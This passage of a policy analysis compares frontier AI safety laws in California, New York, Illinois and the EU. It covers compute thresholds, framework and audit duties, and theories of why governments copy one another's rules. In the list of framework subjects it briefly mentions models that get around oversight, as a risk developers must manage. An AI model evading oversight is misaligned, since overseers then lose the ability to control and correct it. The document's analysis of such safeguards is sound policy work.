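Lehane worries particularly about start-ups, but the laws as written give less support for that concern. New York's law and California's framework duty apply only to large developers, so most start-ups don't have to write a safety framework in either state. The concern would be stronger if legislators extended the duties to smaller companies. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed amendments could then act as a "moat" that protects established firms from newcomers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary.

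When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it made a different economic argument for a common duty. It wrote that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A company loses less by publishing awkward test results if its rivals must publish theirs. This is a reason to cover all the leading developers, but that can be done without every government having the same law.

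### Evidence that outsiders can compare

Before California passed its disclosure law, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed a template for such a law that legislators could use at state, federal or international level. Covered developers would publish a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, and certify that they were following it. With each new model, they would publish a system card summarising the tests, their results and the safeguards the model needed. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who exposed the lie. Anthropic suggested covering companies with around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

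It deliberately left the content of the frameworks open, because methods for evaluating models can go out of date within months. Its purpose was to produce evidence: if every large developer had to publish, the public could tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones, and legislators could judge whether they needed stricter rules. Companies would also no longer be free to stop publishing as their models became more powerful.

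Outside groups already make such comparisons. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI, which also grades developers, gave the best company 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management. Published documents evidently help outsiders find weak practices. They are less useful for ranking two companies that both test, because each chooses its own tests and thresholds, and a pass at one may mean less than a pass at the other.

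Regulators can also get comparable evidence with less convergence than the cost argument requires. When a developer puts its framework online for California, regulators in Illinois and Brussels can read it too. One well-enforced publication law could therefore supply most of the evidence, even if every other jurisdiction chose licensing. But companies send incident reports to agencies privately, so agencies can combine these reports only if they are allowed to share them and if they count the same kinds of events as incidents.

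### Adding audits to the base

Some governments have already strengthened the common design. Illinois added an audit duty, and California has since added to its own law. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks. The law sets up a process for designating qualified assessors. Other states could use this process if they decided to make assessments compulsory.

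Before Newsom signed SB 813, OpenAI had endorsed both it and a bill on registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admitted that the company had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills it now supported, and had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities.

Anthropic has raised its demands further. In June 2026, it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had supported the state transparency laws but that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". Its detailed proposal (Anthropic, 2026) would keep the published safety framework and add a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the most capable models and publish its own view of the risk. Anthropic also wants governments to have some way to block or deter dangerous releases.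 Under one option, an agency could seek a ban on new releases from a developer if an evaluation had found that its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. That option comes close to licensing, and it builds on the shared design.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who should strengthen the shared rules. According to Terms.Law (2026), which draws on reporting by POLITICO, Anthropic hopes each state's law will go further than the last, while OpenAI wants the states' laws to match. OpenAI pressed Governor Hochul to align New York's bill with California's law instead of exceeding it. Both companies supported the Illinois bill.

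A Massachusetts proposal would have developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. In early September 2026, Anthropic supported it while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Days later, Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported independent audits in Massachusetts. Both accounts can be true, because an audit in OpenAI's sense checks whether a company follows its framework and the law, whereas a technical assessment examines the models and their dangers. OpenAI would rather have the federal government require technical assessments. Its promise not to freeze requirements is therefore narrower than it sounds, since it leaves states limited room to require such assessments themselves.

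### A minimum common denominator

CSIS favours building a federal law on the states' work, but it calls the most widely accepted measures "the minimum common denominator" that interested parties could agree on. The measures became common partly because legislators removed the clauses that companies resisted most. Adopting them in more jurisdictions would make compliance easier but might not make any model safer.

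Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes a more specific objection in a paper on why SB 53 would be an inadequate federal standard. The law holds developers to their own commitments but sets no minimum standard for them. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. Anthropic is right that SB 53 prevents companies from abandoning their commitments quietly, but they can still do so publicly. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

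ARI lists four things that SB 53 lacks. Governments and companies have since responded to some of them.

| Missing from SB 53, according to ARI | What others have added or proposed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Illinois requires outside audits; OpenAI wants yearly audits nationally | California and New York do not require audits |
| Minimum standards | Anthropic suggests penalties when an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe | No state law sets a minimum level of safety |
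| Power to update the rules | Anthropic wants an agency to review coverage every year | California's technology department can only recommend changes |
| Emergency response | Anthropic suggests restricting models already in use in extreme cases | OpenAI would leave release decisions to developers |

Supporters of the common design can fairly reply that legislators have started on verification, and could do so quickly because companies' frameworks already gave auditors written commitments to check. But audits don't repair a weak framework, because if a company promises very little and does exactly that, the auditor has to report that it complied. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, written after all three states had acted, still found no law that required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

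New York's experience counts against the reply. When ARI criticised SB 53, it called the legislature's version of the RAISE Act a better model because it required reasonable safeguards and barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk. The final text dropped the ban as the bill moved towards California's. Harmonization was part of the argument for giving up a stronger rule that the legislature had already passed.

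A federal law could make later improvements harder still. ARI points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can amend SB 53, whereas Congress may take years to change a law even with general agreement. A ceiling on state rules would also stop Illinois or any other state from adding further requirements. OpenAI says federal institutions should keep updating their standards, but its blueprint would still have Congress preempt the states. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in its own proposal, and only for the specific functions Congress had taken over. ARI sets similar limits and would rule out preemption by any law that left developers to write their own safety standards.

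## The case that the convergence is shallow and reversible

The lock-in argument and the plan to build on a common base both assume that the jurisdictions have much the same rule and will keep wanting it. A sceptic can question both assumptions, because the texts share a method but differ on what it applies to, and governments' reasons for adopting them may not last. Evidence for the second point comes mostly from political science research on older policies, such as smoking restrictions and welfare reform.

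### The same method for different models and harms

CSIS compared six state bills, the safety chapter of the European code, the Seoul commitments and a transparency proposal from Anthropic. The state bills are California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. All nine texts share four duties, but CSIS found much less agreement, especially between Europe and the American states, on whom the texts bind, which models they cover, which risks developers must consider and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

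| | California, New York and Illinois | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations; the main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in revenue | Trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or smaller models that the EU's AI Office designates |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, loss of control over AI | The same, plus risks to society such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights |
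| Harms | Catastrophes on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Serious incidents, which can include the death of one person or harm to infrastructure, rights or the environment |

CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more were above only the European one, which means the European threshold covers about six times as many models. The rules also cover different risks. If a company found that its new model was unusually good at manipulating voters, the company would be expected to assess and reduce that risk under the European code, but not under the state laws unless the manipulation could also lead to one of the catastrophes they cover.

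The choice of texts probably makes the agreement look wider than it is. Six of the nine come from American states whose legislators borrow from one another, and a seventh is Anthropic's template for such laws, so the texts do not represent nine independent decisions to regulate in the same way. The comparison would also leave out any country that had chosen a completely different approach, because it covers only texts that regulate frontier developers.

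Haley Fine, a privacy lawyer at the radio company SiriusXM, sees even less in common. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, she argues that the similarities hardly go beyond the one in the title. But much of her contrast comes from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and for organisations that use AI, and SB 53 doesn't try to cover either. Joseph Dunne, writing for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, compares the same high-risk rules with a draft federal bill and reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks both follow the template of product safety law: define the product, check it against requirements before sale and report accidents. He concedes that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't fit this template, and those are the rules that matter for frontier developers.

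Fine identifies a difference in penalties that would matter to any large developer. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million, while most breaches of the AI Act can cost up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. The two laws can therefore give a company very different incentives to comply, even where they require a similar document.

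This weakens the lock-in argument across the Atlantic. California and the EU already use different criteria for which models to cover, so either could change its threshold without losing a compatibility benefit. The argument is stronger among the three states, whose definitions are much closer.

### Why governments copy one another

Similar laws don't prove that governments influenced one another, since each may have reacted independently to the same problem. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) use "diffusion" only where earlier choices elsewhere systematically affect a government's decision. They describe four ways this can happen: learning, emulation (or imitation), coercion and competition. Each suggests different conditions under which a government would drop the rule.

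| Mechanism | Why a government adopts the rule | When it might drop the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Experience elsewhere suggests that the rule works | New evidence suggests that it doesn't |
| Imitation | The government wants to resemble one it admires | The admired government changes course, or fashion does |
| Pressure | A stronger power makes refusal costly | The pressure ends |
| Competition | Rivals' rules affect its trade and investment | Leaving no longer costs business |

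The last column is an inference, because diffusion research mostly studies why governments adopt policies. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) separated the four mechanisms by tracking smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. It compares learning to avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

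They measured the opportunity to learn by the share of a state's population that already lived under local smoking restrictions. A 10 percent increase in that share went with 49 percent higher odds that another city would adopt one. To measure imitation, they checked whether the nearest larger city had a restriction. If it did, the smaller city was about three times as likely to adopt one in any given year. Competition worked against adoption, since a city could lose restaurant customers to neighbours that still allowed smoking. Three such neighbours of equal size lowered the odds by 14 percent. A state law that barred local rules lowered them by 94 percent.

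These figures come from separate tests of each mechanism. When Shipan and Volden tested all four together, the estimated effect of imitation shrank by more than half, because much of what had looked like imitation was learning. Imitation also faded fastest, with an effect almost 50 percent smaller when they used what other cities had done two years earlier, while the effects of learning and competition shrank by less than a quarter.

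The study measured how long a large city's example makes other cities more likely to follow it. Cities left the data once they adopted a restriction, so the study doesn't show whether imitated rules last. Repeals were rare even though imitation had helped the restrictions spread, which is a reason not to predict how long a rule will last from how it was adopted.

Volden's *Failures* (2016) is a more direct test, because it studies when states abandon policies. It compares the welfare-to-work policies of the 50 American states in pairs from 1997 to 2002. Where both states had the same policy and it failed in one, the other became much more likely to abandon it. A policy failed if it did not get people into jobs, shrink the welfare rolls or reduce poverty. The effect was larger between states with similar ideologies and where the legislature was more professional. In the Batten School's *New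 Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, Volden goes further and says that states learn from failures elsewhere only if they have highly professional legislatures.

This is good evidence that American states can leave a policy they share with others. It applies less well to frontier AI because welfare programmes produce regular figures on jobs and poverty, while safety frameworks are meant to prevent rare disasters. A legislature can learn little from a year without a disaster about whether the frameworks helped.

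Competition can undo a rule as well as spread it. Simmons and colleagues explain that countries can keep strict regulation as long as their competitors do the same. If one of them loosens its rules and attracts investment, the others have a strong reason to follow, even if they preferred the old rules. In the same collection, Duane Swank found that competition for investment led other countries to adopt market-friendly corporate taxes after the United States changed its own in 1986. The effect was strongest in economies organised like the American one.

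Frontier AI rules are less exposed to this kind of unravelling. A developer can't escape the European rules by moving its offices, because those rules apply to models it markets in the EU. A government that loosened its own rules to attract developers would therefore have little to offer those that still wanted European customers. Competition for developers thus gives governments little reason either to abandon the shared design or to keep it.

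### How the AI rules spread

Pressure explains little about the three state laws. According to Simmons and colleagues, showing coercion requires identifying the stronger power, establishing that it favoured the policy and tracing how it exerted its influence. In the United States, the obvious stronger power is the federal government, but it has been opposing state AI laws.

A limited kind of learning is a better explanation. Governor Hochul signed New York's law about three months after California enacted SB 53, too soon for anyone to know whether SB 53 had made any model safer. But New York's lawmakers could see that California's governor, who had vetoed a stricter bill, was willing to sign SB 53. Shipan and Volden count political lessons like this as learning too. A rule that spread because it was easy to pass could lose support once lawmakers could easily pass something else.

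Imitation probably also helps explain why New York adopted so much of California's text. But the states were not following an international trend. After the first two AI safety summits, the Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the British and American AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names. California, New York and Illinois all enacted their laws after these changes, and the Illinois governor signed SB 315 more than a year later, on 6 July 2026. This timing counts against sceptics who expect the laws to disappear when governments elsewhere lose interest.

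### The Brussels effect and the shared experts

A familiar explanation for similar regulation is the "Brussels effect", the EU's ability to spread its rules to the rest of the world through its market, without needing a treaty or sanctions. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, introduced the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Companies that want to sell in Europe follow EU rules, some find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, and other governments may then write the same standards into their own laws.

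The theory has five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce rules and the political will to make them strict. It must also regulate something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers, and companies must find it impractical to vary their products or production by market. This last condition is only partly true of frontier AI. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so a European rule that changed how developers trained their models could affect users everywhere. Reporting is much easier to vary, since a developer can send EU regulators a detailed risk assessment and publish less elsewhere.

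CSIS allows for some European influence but doubts that the Brussels effect explains the similarity, partly because the first internationally influential document on frontier AI was American, President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order's compute threshold served as a reference for state legislators and European negotiators. CSIS attributes the similarity to the overlap in people and organisations, and calls this coevolution.

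Besides Yoshua Bengio, CSIS cites Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of the European code's working group on transparency. Several civil society groups took part in both the European process and the American bills, and some of them had the same philanthropic funders. State legislators coordinated with one another. Because the industry is so concentrated, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the main companies advising regulators on both sides of the Atlantic. CSIS also notes that voices from the Global South were absent.

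The overlap makes coevolution plausible, but CSIS gives few examples of a person or company carrying a particular clause from one text to another. The EU also enacted the AI Act in June 2024, more than a year before California passed SB 53. And CSIS urges Washington not to treat the state laws as imports from Europe.

The two explanations have different consequences for a government that wants to leave. If companies follow European rules worldwide, the shared design depends heavily on Europe, and a looser European rule could weaken it everywhere. If a small circle of experts, companies and advocates persuaded each government, a government could leave by taking advice from other people, with no market pressure to overcome.

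### Large markets can refuse

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, gives another reason to doubt that a shared rule can bind a powerful government. In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay summarising his book *All Politics Is Global*, he argues that effective global regulation requires agreement between the governments of the largest markets, then the United States and the EU, and that their agreement is enough. Globalisation gives them more to gain from coordinating, but it hardly makes their existing rules easier to change. If changing those rules is hard enough, they refuse to coordinate.

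His clearest case is genetically modified food. The United States and the EU had different preferences, and farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups could not easily avoid the effects of a change. Each government promoted its own standard in international bodies that favoured that standard. Neither persuaded the other, and other countries split between them. In the Doha Declaration of 2001, poorer countries won more freedom to protect public health under drug patent rules, but the United States then signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent terms. A government with a large market can often respond to a common rule it dislikes by negotiating a different one elsewhere.

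Drezner's argument seems to conflict with Bradford's view that other states can do little to constrain Europe's regulatory power, but the two are partly about different things. A company can follow a European rule worldwide even if its own government refuses to enact it, as Dunne's example of data protection suggests. For frontier AI, Drezner's argument implies that the shared design lacks the backing it needs, because the EU and the US federal government have not agreed on binding rules. California's market is large, but Congress can override its law.

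The same theory supports the sceptics less over the long run. Drezner thinks that change becomes more expensive as domestic interests invest in the existing rules, and he expects coordination to be hardest in mature or immobile sectors. Frontier AI is young, and few businesses depend on its regulations yet, so leaving the shared design may cost less in 2026 than it will later.

He also warns about standards too loose to have any real effect, which *Globalization and Global Governance* (Cato Unbound, 2007), a response to his essay, calls "sham standards". Simmons and colleagues describe a similar pattern in labour law. Many countries ratified treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but only developed countries then spent more on welfare. A government has little reason to repeal a rule that requires almost nothing of it. If the framework laws lasted for that reason, their survival would be evidence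 that they are weak, not that they are locked in.

### The experts may prefer to stay

Defenders of the lock-in argument can also use the shared-experts explanation. A legislature that wants to revise its law will probably consult many of the same experts again, and they know the existing design best. Companies will also defend procedures they have already paid for.

Experts can also affect which evidence governments take seriously. Another study in the 2006 collection, by Chang Kil Lee and David Strang, examined why wealthy countries cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments responded to evidence that smaller public sectors helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger ones did. Simmons and colleagues attribute this to an influential community of experts who had defined downsizing as the solution. If AI policy experts are equally attached to published frameworks,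 they may treat an accident as a reason to write better frameworks and never seriously consider licensing. Learning would then protect against lock-in much less than the sceptics hope.

However, not everyone who worked on these texts wants to preserve them. Bengio and Anthropic, for example, have called for stricter rules than the states adopted. Advisers who work with several governments could also tell each one what the others are planning, which would reduce the uncertainty that keeps governments waiting in the coordination game. This could help all of them move together, although the same network makes it harder for one to leave alone.

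The disagreement between the three positions comes down largely to three questions of fact:

1. **How alike are the rules?** If the definitions and duties differ in ways that force companies to do separate work for each jurisdiction, there is little compatibility benefit to lose.
2. **What happens to governments that depart?** Lost investment, delayed products or weaker cooperation between regulators would support the lock-in argument. Lobbying or federal pressure would not, unless it depended on other jurisdictions having the same rule.
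3. **Have harmonised rules in other fields resisted change?** Drug testing and accounting have longer records than AI regulation, and can show whether governments kept a common rule after they had come to prefer another.

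## How training-compute thresholds were copied from law to law

The coverage test is the easiest part of the frontier AI rules to compare because most of the texts express it as a number of arithmetic operations, 10²⁶ in the three states and 10²⁵ in the EU. The number is also easy to change, since a legislature could replace 10²⁶ with 10²⁷ in a one-sentence bill. If governments still found it hard to change because others used the same figure, that would be good evidence for the lock-in argument.

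### What the threshold counts

A compute threshold is based on the total number of additions and multiplications that a developer's chips perform while training a model, however long the training takes. CSIS expands "FLOPs" as floating-point operations per second, but that measures a computer's speed, and none of the laws uses speed to decide which models to cover.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) published on 1 November 2023, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and a separate one of 10²⁰ operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster of that speed, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

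For a model that learns from text, a common estimate of the total is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, training uses each parameter in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is over both the American and European thresholds. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is over only the European one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is almost exactly that size, and Epoch AI puts its training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

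The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to add the compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes to that of the first training run. A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in its first run and 2 × 10²⁵ in later training would exceed the threshold.

### From a stopgap to state law

Executive Order 14110 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to give the government information about their training, security and safety tests. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models this rule covered and to update the definition regularly. The 10²⁶ threshold applied only until the Secretary issued the first definition.

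California's SB 1047 used the same compute threshold in 2024 and added a cost test. New York's legislature chose different tests in June 2025, which Gluck sets out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The final New York law then adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, as Latham & Watkins explains in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Greenberg Traurig in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

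| Text | Operations in training | Cost or revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | At least 10²⁵, or designation by the AI Office | None |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | More than 10²⁶ | $100 million in computing costs, with a lower tier for fine-tuned models |
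| New York RAISE Act, legislature's version of June 2025 | More than 10²⁶, or a smaller model distilled from one that large | More than $100 million in computing costs, or $5 million for a distilled model |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | More than 10²⁶ | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | As in California |

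The three states passed their laws after President Trump had rescinded the order that supplied the 10²⁶ threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the rescission to 20 January 2025. Using the same threshold made the states' laws compatible with one another, but by then there was no federal order in force for them to match. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard.

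New York's change to the revenue test also removed its clause on distillation, a technique in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Legislators may have had their own reason to drop this stricter rule, though it looks as if the state did so to match its neighbour. CSIS thinks they probably realised that the clause would miss other ways of making small models powerful.

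The states also left out the order's much lower threshold for biological models. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models with broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of uses. A specialised model that designs proteins could therefore fall outside the law no matter how much computing power its developer used to train it.

### Europe's lower line and its exceptions

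The EU sets two training-compute thresholds. Above 10²³ operations, a provider of a general-purpose model must produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. The duties that resemble the American ones, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, begin at 10²⁵ operations.

The AI Office can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. An annex to the AI Act, summarised by Bommasani and colleagues, lists what it may consider: the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost, time and energy of training, the results of capability tests, and the model's reach in the European market. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users can meet the criterion for reach. A scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model that the numerical criteria don't cover.

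No American state has this power. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if he concluded that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS compares this clause to the European power, although the attorney general could not have covered more developers without a new law. The legislature dropped the clause, but it acknowledged in the final act's findings that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and that it might then need to legislate again.

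### How many models are over each line

Few developers publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. CSIS cites the latest count, from May 2026, which puts about eighteen models above the European line of 10²⁵. But Epoch AI had already listed 33 models above that line, apparently in mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. CSIS describes its figure as covering notable models on the market, so it may exclude older models that companies have withdrawn. The ratio of about six to one between the numbers of models above the two lines is therefore very rough.

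The lists also disagree about particular models. CSIS names Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 as the three above the American threshold. Epoch's older list puts GPT-4.5 below it, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and Claude Opus 4 above it, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch calls the Claude estimate speculative. When Epoch infers training compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would be enough to put GPT-4.5 above the threshold. All three models CSIS names came out in 2025. It names none from 2026, more likely because estimates are missing than because training compute stopped growing.

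Forecasts are higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (with a range of about 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to either handle many models or keep raising the threshold.

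The pressure to raise the compute threshold should be weaker in the states, because their revenue test limits how many companies owe the main duties even if hundreds of models cross 10²⁶ operations. The EU has no such test, so its AI Office would have to deal with every company that reached 10²⁵.

### What the number misses

The main technical objection is that training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Bommasani and colleagues point out that algorithms keep improving, so developers can get the same abilities from less compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be an example. Epoch estimates that its training took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly less than the 3.6 × 10²⁵ for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both estimates are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that the newer model needed more.

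A model's design also affects its training compute, because some models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model in the earlier calculation used 50 billion parameters per token, training it would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

Distillation can lower the count much further. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens generated by a larger model would take about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than 1 percent of the American threshold. SB 53 counts later changes to an existing model, but a small model trained from scratch probably isn't a change to the large one, so its developer might not have to include the large model's training.

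Finally, a developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. No threshold in the table counts this extra computation. It also prevents outsiders from reliably inferring training compute from performance, so Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores. Epoch AI thinks the smaller versions, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, probably took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train.

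The usual reply is that the number is only a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues accept the objections and advise against using training compute alone, but think it may work as an easy way to identify models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check it. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative, but they can't be run until the model exists.

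SB 53 partly follows this approach. Its compute threshold and revenue test determine which companies must write a safety framework, and the framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities. A first filter can safely catch too many models, because later tests will clear the harmless ones. Missing a dangerous model is a much worse problem, because the law doesn't require anyone to test models below the threshold. Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold is a reasonable answer to it, but the states have no equivalent.

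California's revenue test may widen the gap. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against tests based on general features of a company, because small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential models. Michigan's pending bill uses spending thresholds instead of a compute threshold. It covers developers that spend over $5 million on a model and at least $100 million on all their models in a year.

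### Who can change the number

Biden's order let one cabinet secretary redefine the threshold. The states put the same number into statutes, where it is harder to change.

California's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions, the first by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can amend the definitions, and it need not follow the advice. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. If Congress chose a threshold of 10²⁷, for example, the department would have to recommend 10²⁷ or explain why that figure would defeat the act's purpose. This requirement promotes convergence regardless of how hard it would be for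 California to differ.

Changing the compute threshold in New York or Illinois would probably take a new act, because the threshold is part of each law's definition of a frontier model. New York did give a new office in its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, and according to Morrison Foerster, the office can add reporting and publication requirements. The EU can change its threshold faster, because the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

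None of these governments appears to have changed its threshold, but this is weak evidence of lock-in because they have had little time or reason to. California's first review isn't due until January 2027, when New York begins enforcement and the Illinois law takes effect. The Illinois law's framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

### What a lone change would cost a developer

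Suppose California lowered its threshold to 10²⁵ operations while New York and Illinois stayed at 10²⁶. A large developer already offering Europeans a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations has to assess it for the EU anyway. On the earlier hypothetical figures of 100 for a first framework and 10 for each further filing, California's change would cost this developer about 10. The real cost might be somewhat higher, because California's penalties and reporting rules would also apply to that model. Only a developer that stayed out of Europe and had no model above 10²⁶ would pay the full 100.

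If California instead raised its threshold to 10²⁷ operations, it would give up its oversight of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶. New York, Illinois and the EU would still cover the model, so the developer would avoid only the Californian filing and save about 10.

The EU's position is different because its threshold is the lowest. If the EU alone raised its threshold to 10²⁶, a company whose largest model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would no longer need a framework under any of these laws, and would save the whole 100. Mistral AI might be one such company, since Epoch estimates that its Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10²⁵. Companies with models above 10²⁶ would still need a framework, but would have fewer models to assess.

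The compatibility benefit *b* in the coordination game is close to zero for the threshold number itself, because a developer calculates one compute total for each model and can compare it with two thresholds almost as easily as with one. If California kept 10²⁶ for years after a better figure became available, the effort of passing a bill, opposition from companies or deference to a federal definition would be likelier explanations than compatibility.

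Changing what developers have to count would be more expensive. If California decided that a distilled model's total must include the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from, and New York did not, developers would have to keep two sets of figures. Some would also need data from another company that trained the larger model, and that company might refuse to share it.

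## The duty to publish and follow a safety framework

The framework duty is the best place to look for the compatibility benefit *b*, because a developer may be able to meet several governments' requirements with one document.

### What the framework must cover

California's list is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer has to describe how it approaches ten subjects:

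1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and testing models against them
3. reducing the risks that the tests reveal
4. reviewing test results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights
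8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the ten subjects in the same order and almost the same words. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

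New York requires more detail than California. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026), a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. This rules out a one-line answer, but a company can still describe a weak policy at length. California's wording is easier to satisfy, since a company that uses no outside evaluators could presumably meet the fifth item by saying so.

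The European Code of Practice is more specific. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a provider must define tiers of risk by measurable model capabilities, including at least one tier that its models have not reached. It must estimate when it might develop a model that passes the highest tier, so that authorities can prepare. It should also set trigger points for extra evaluations, such as a certain amount of training compute. California would probably accept a threshold based on the judgement of the company's own experts, but the Code requires a measurable one.

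### From a promise to a legal duty

The Seoul commitments carried no penalty for companies that never published a framework. California's SB 53 makes a large developer liable if it fails to publish a framework, fails to follow it or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

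Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, then skips the test for one model. This would have no legal consequence under the Seoul commitments, but it would violate California law, and telling the public that the test took place could be a second violation. The law excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework itself.

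It is harder to say how a court would count violations. If the company skipped the test on three models, it might have committed one violation or three. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group SaferAI, notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a company breaking its own framework.

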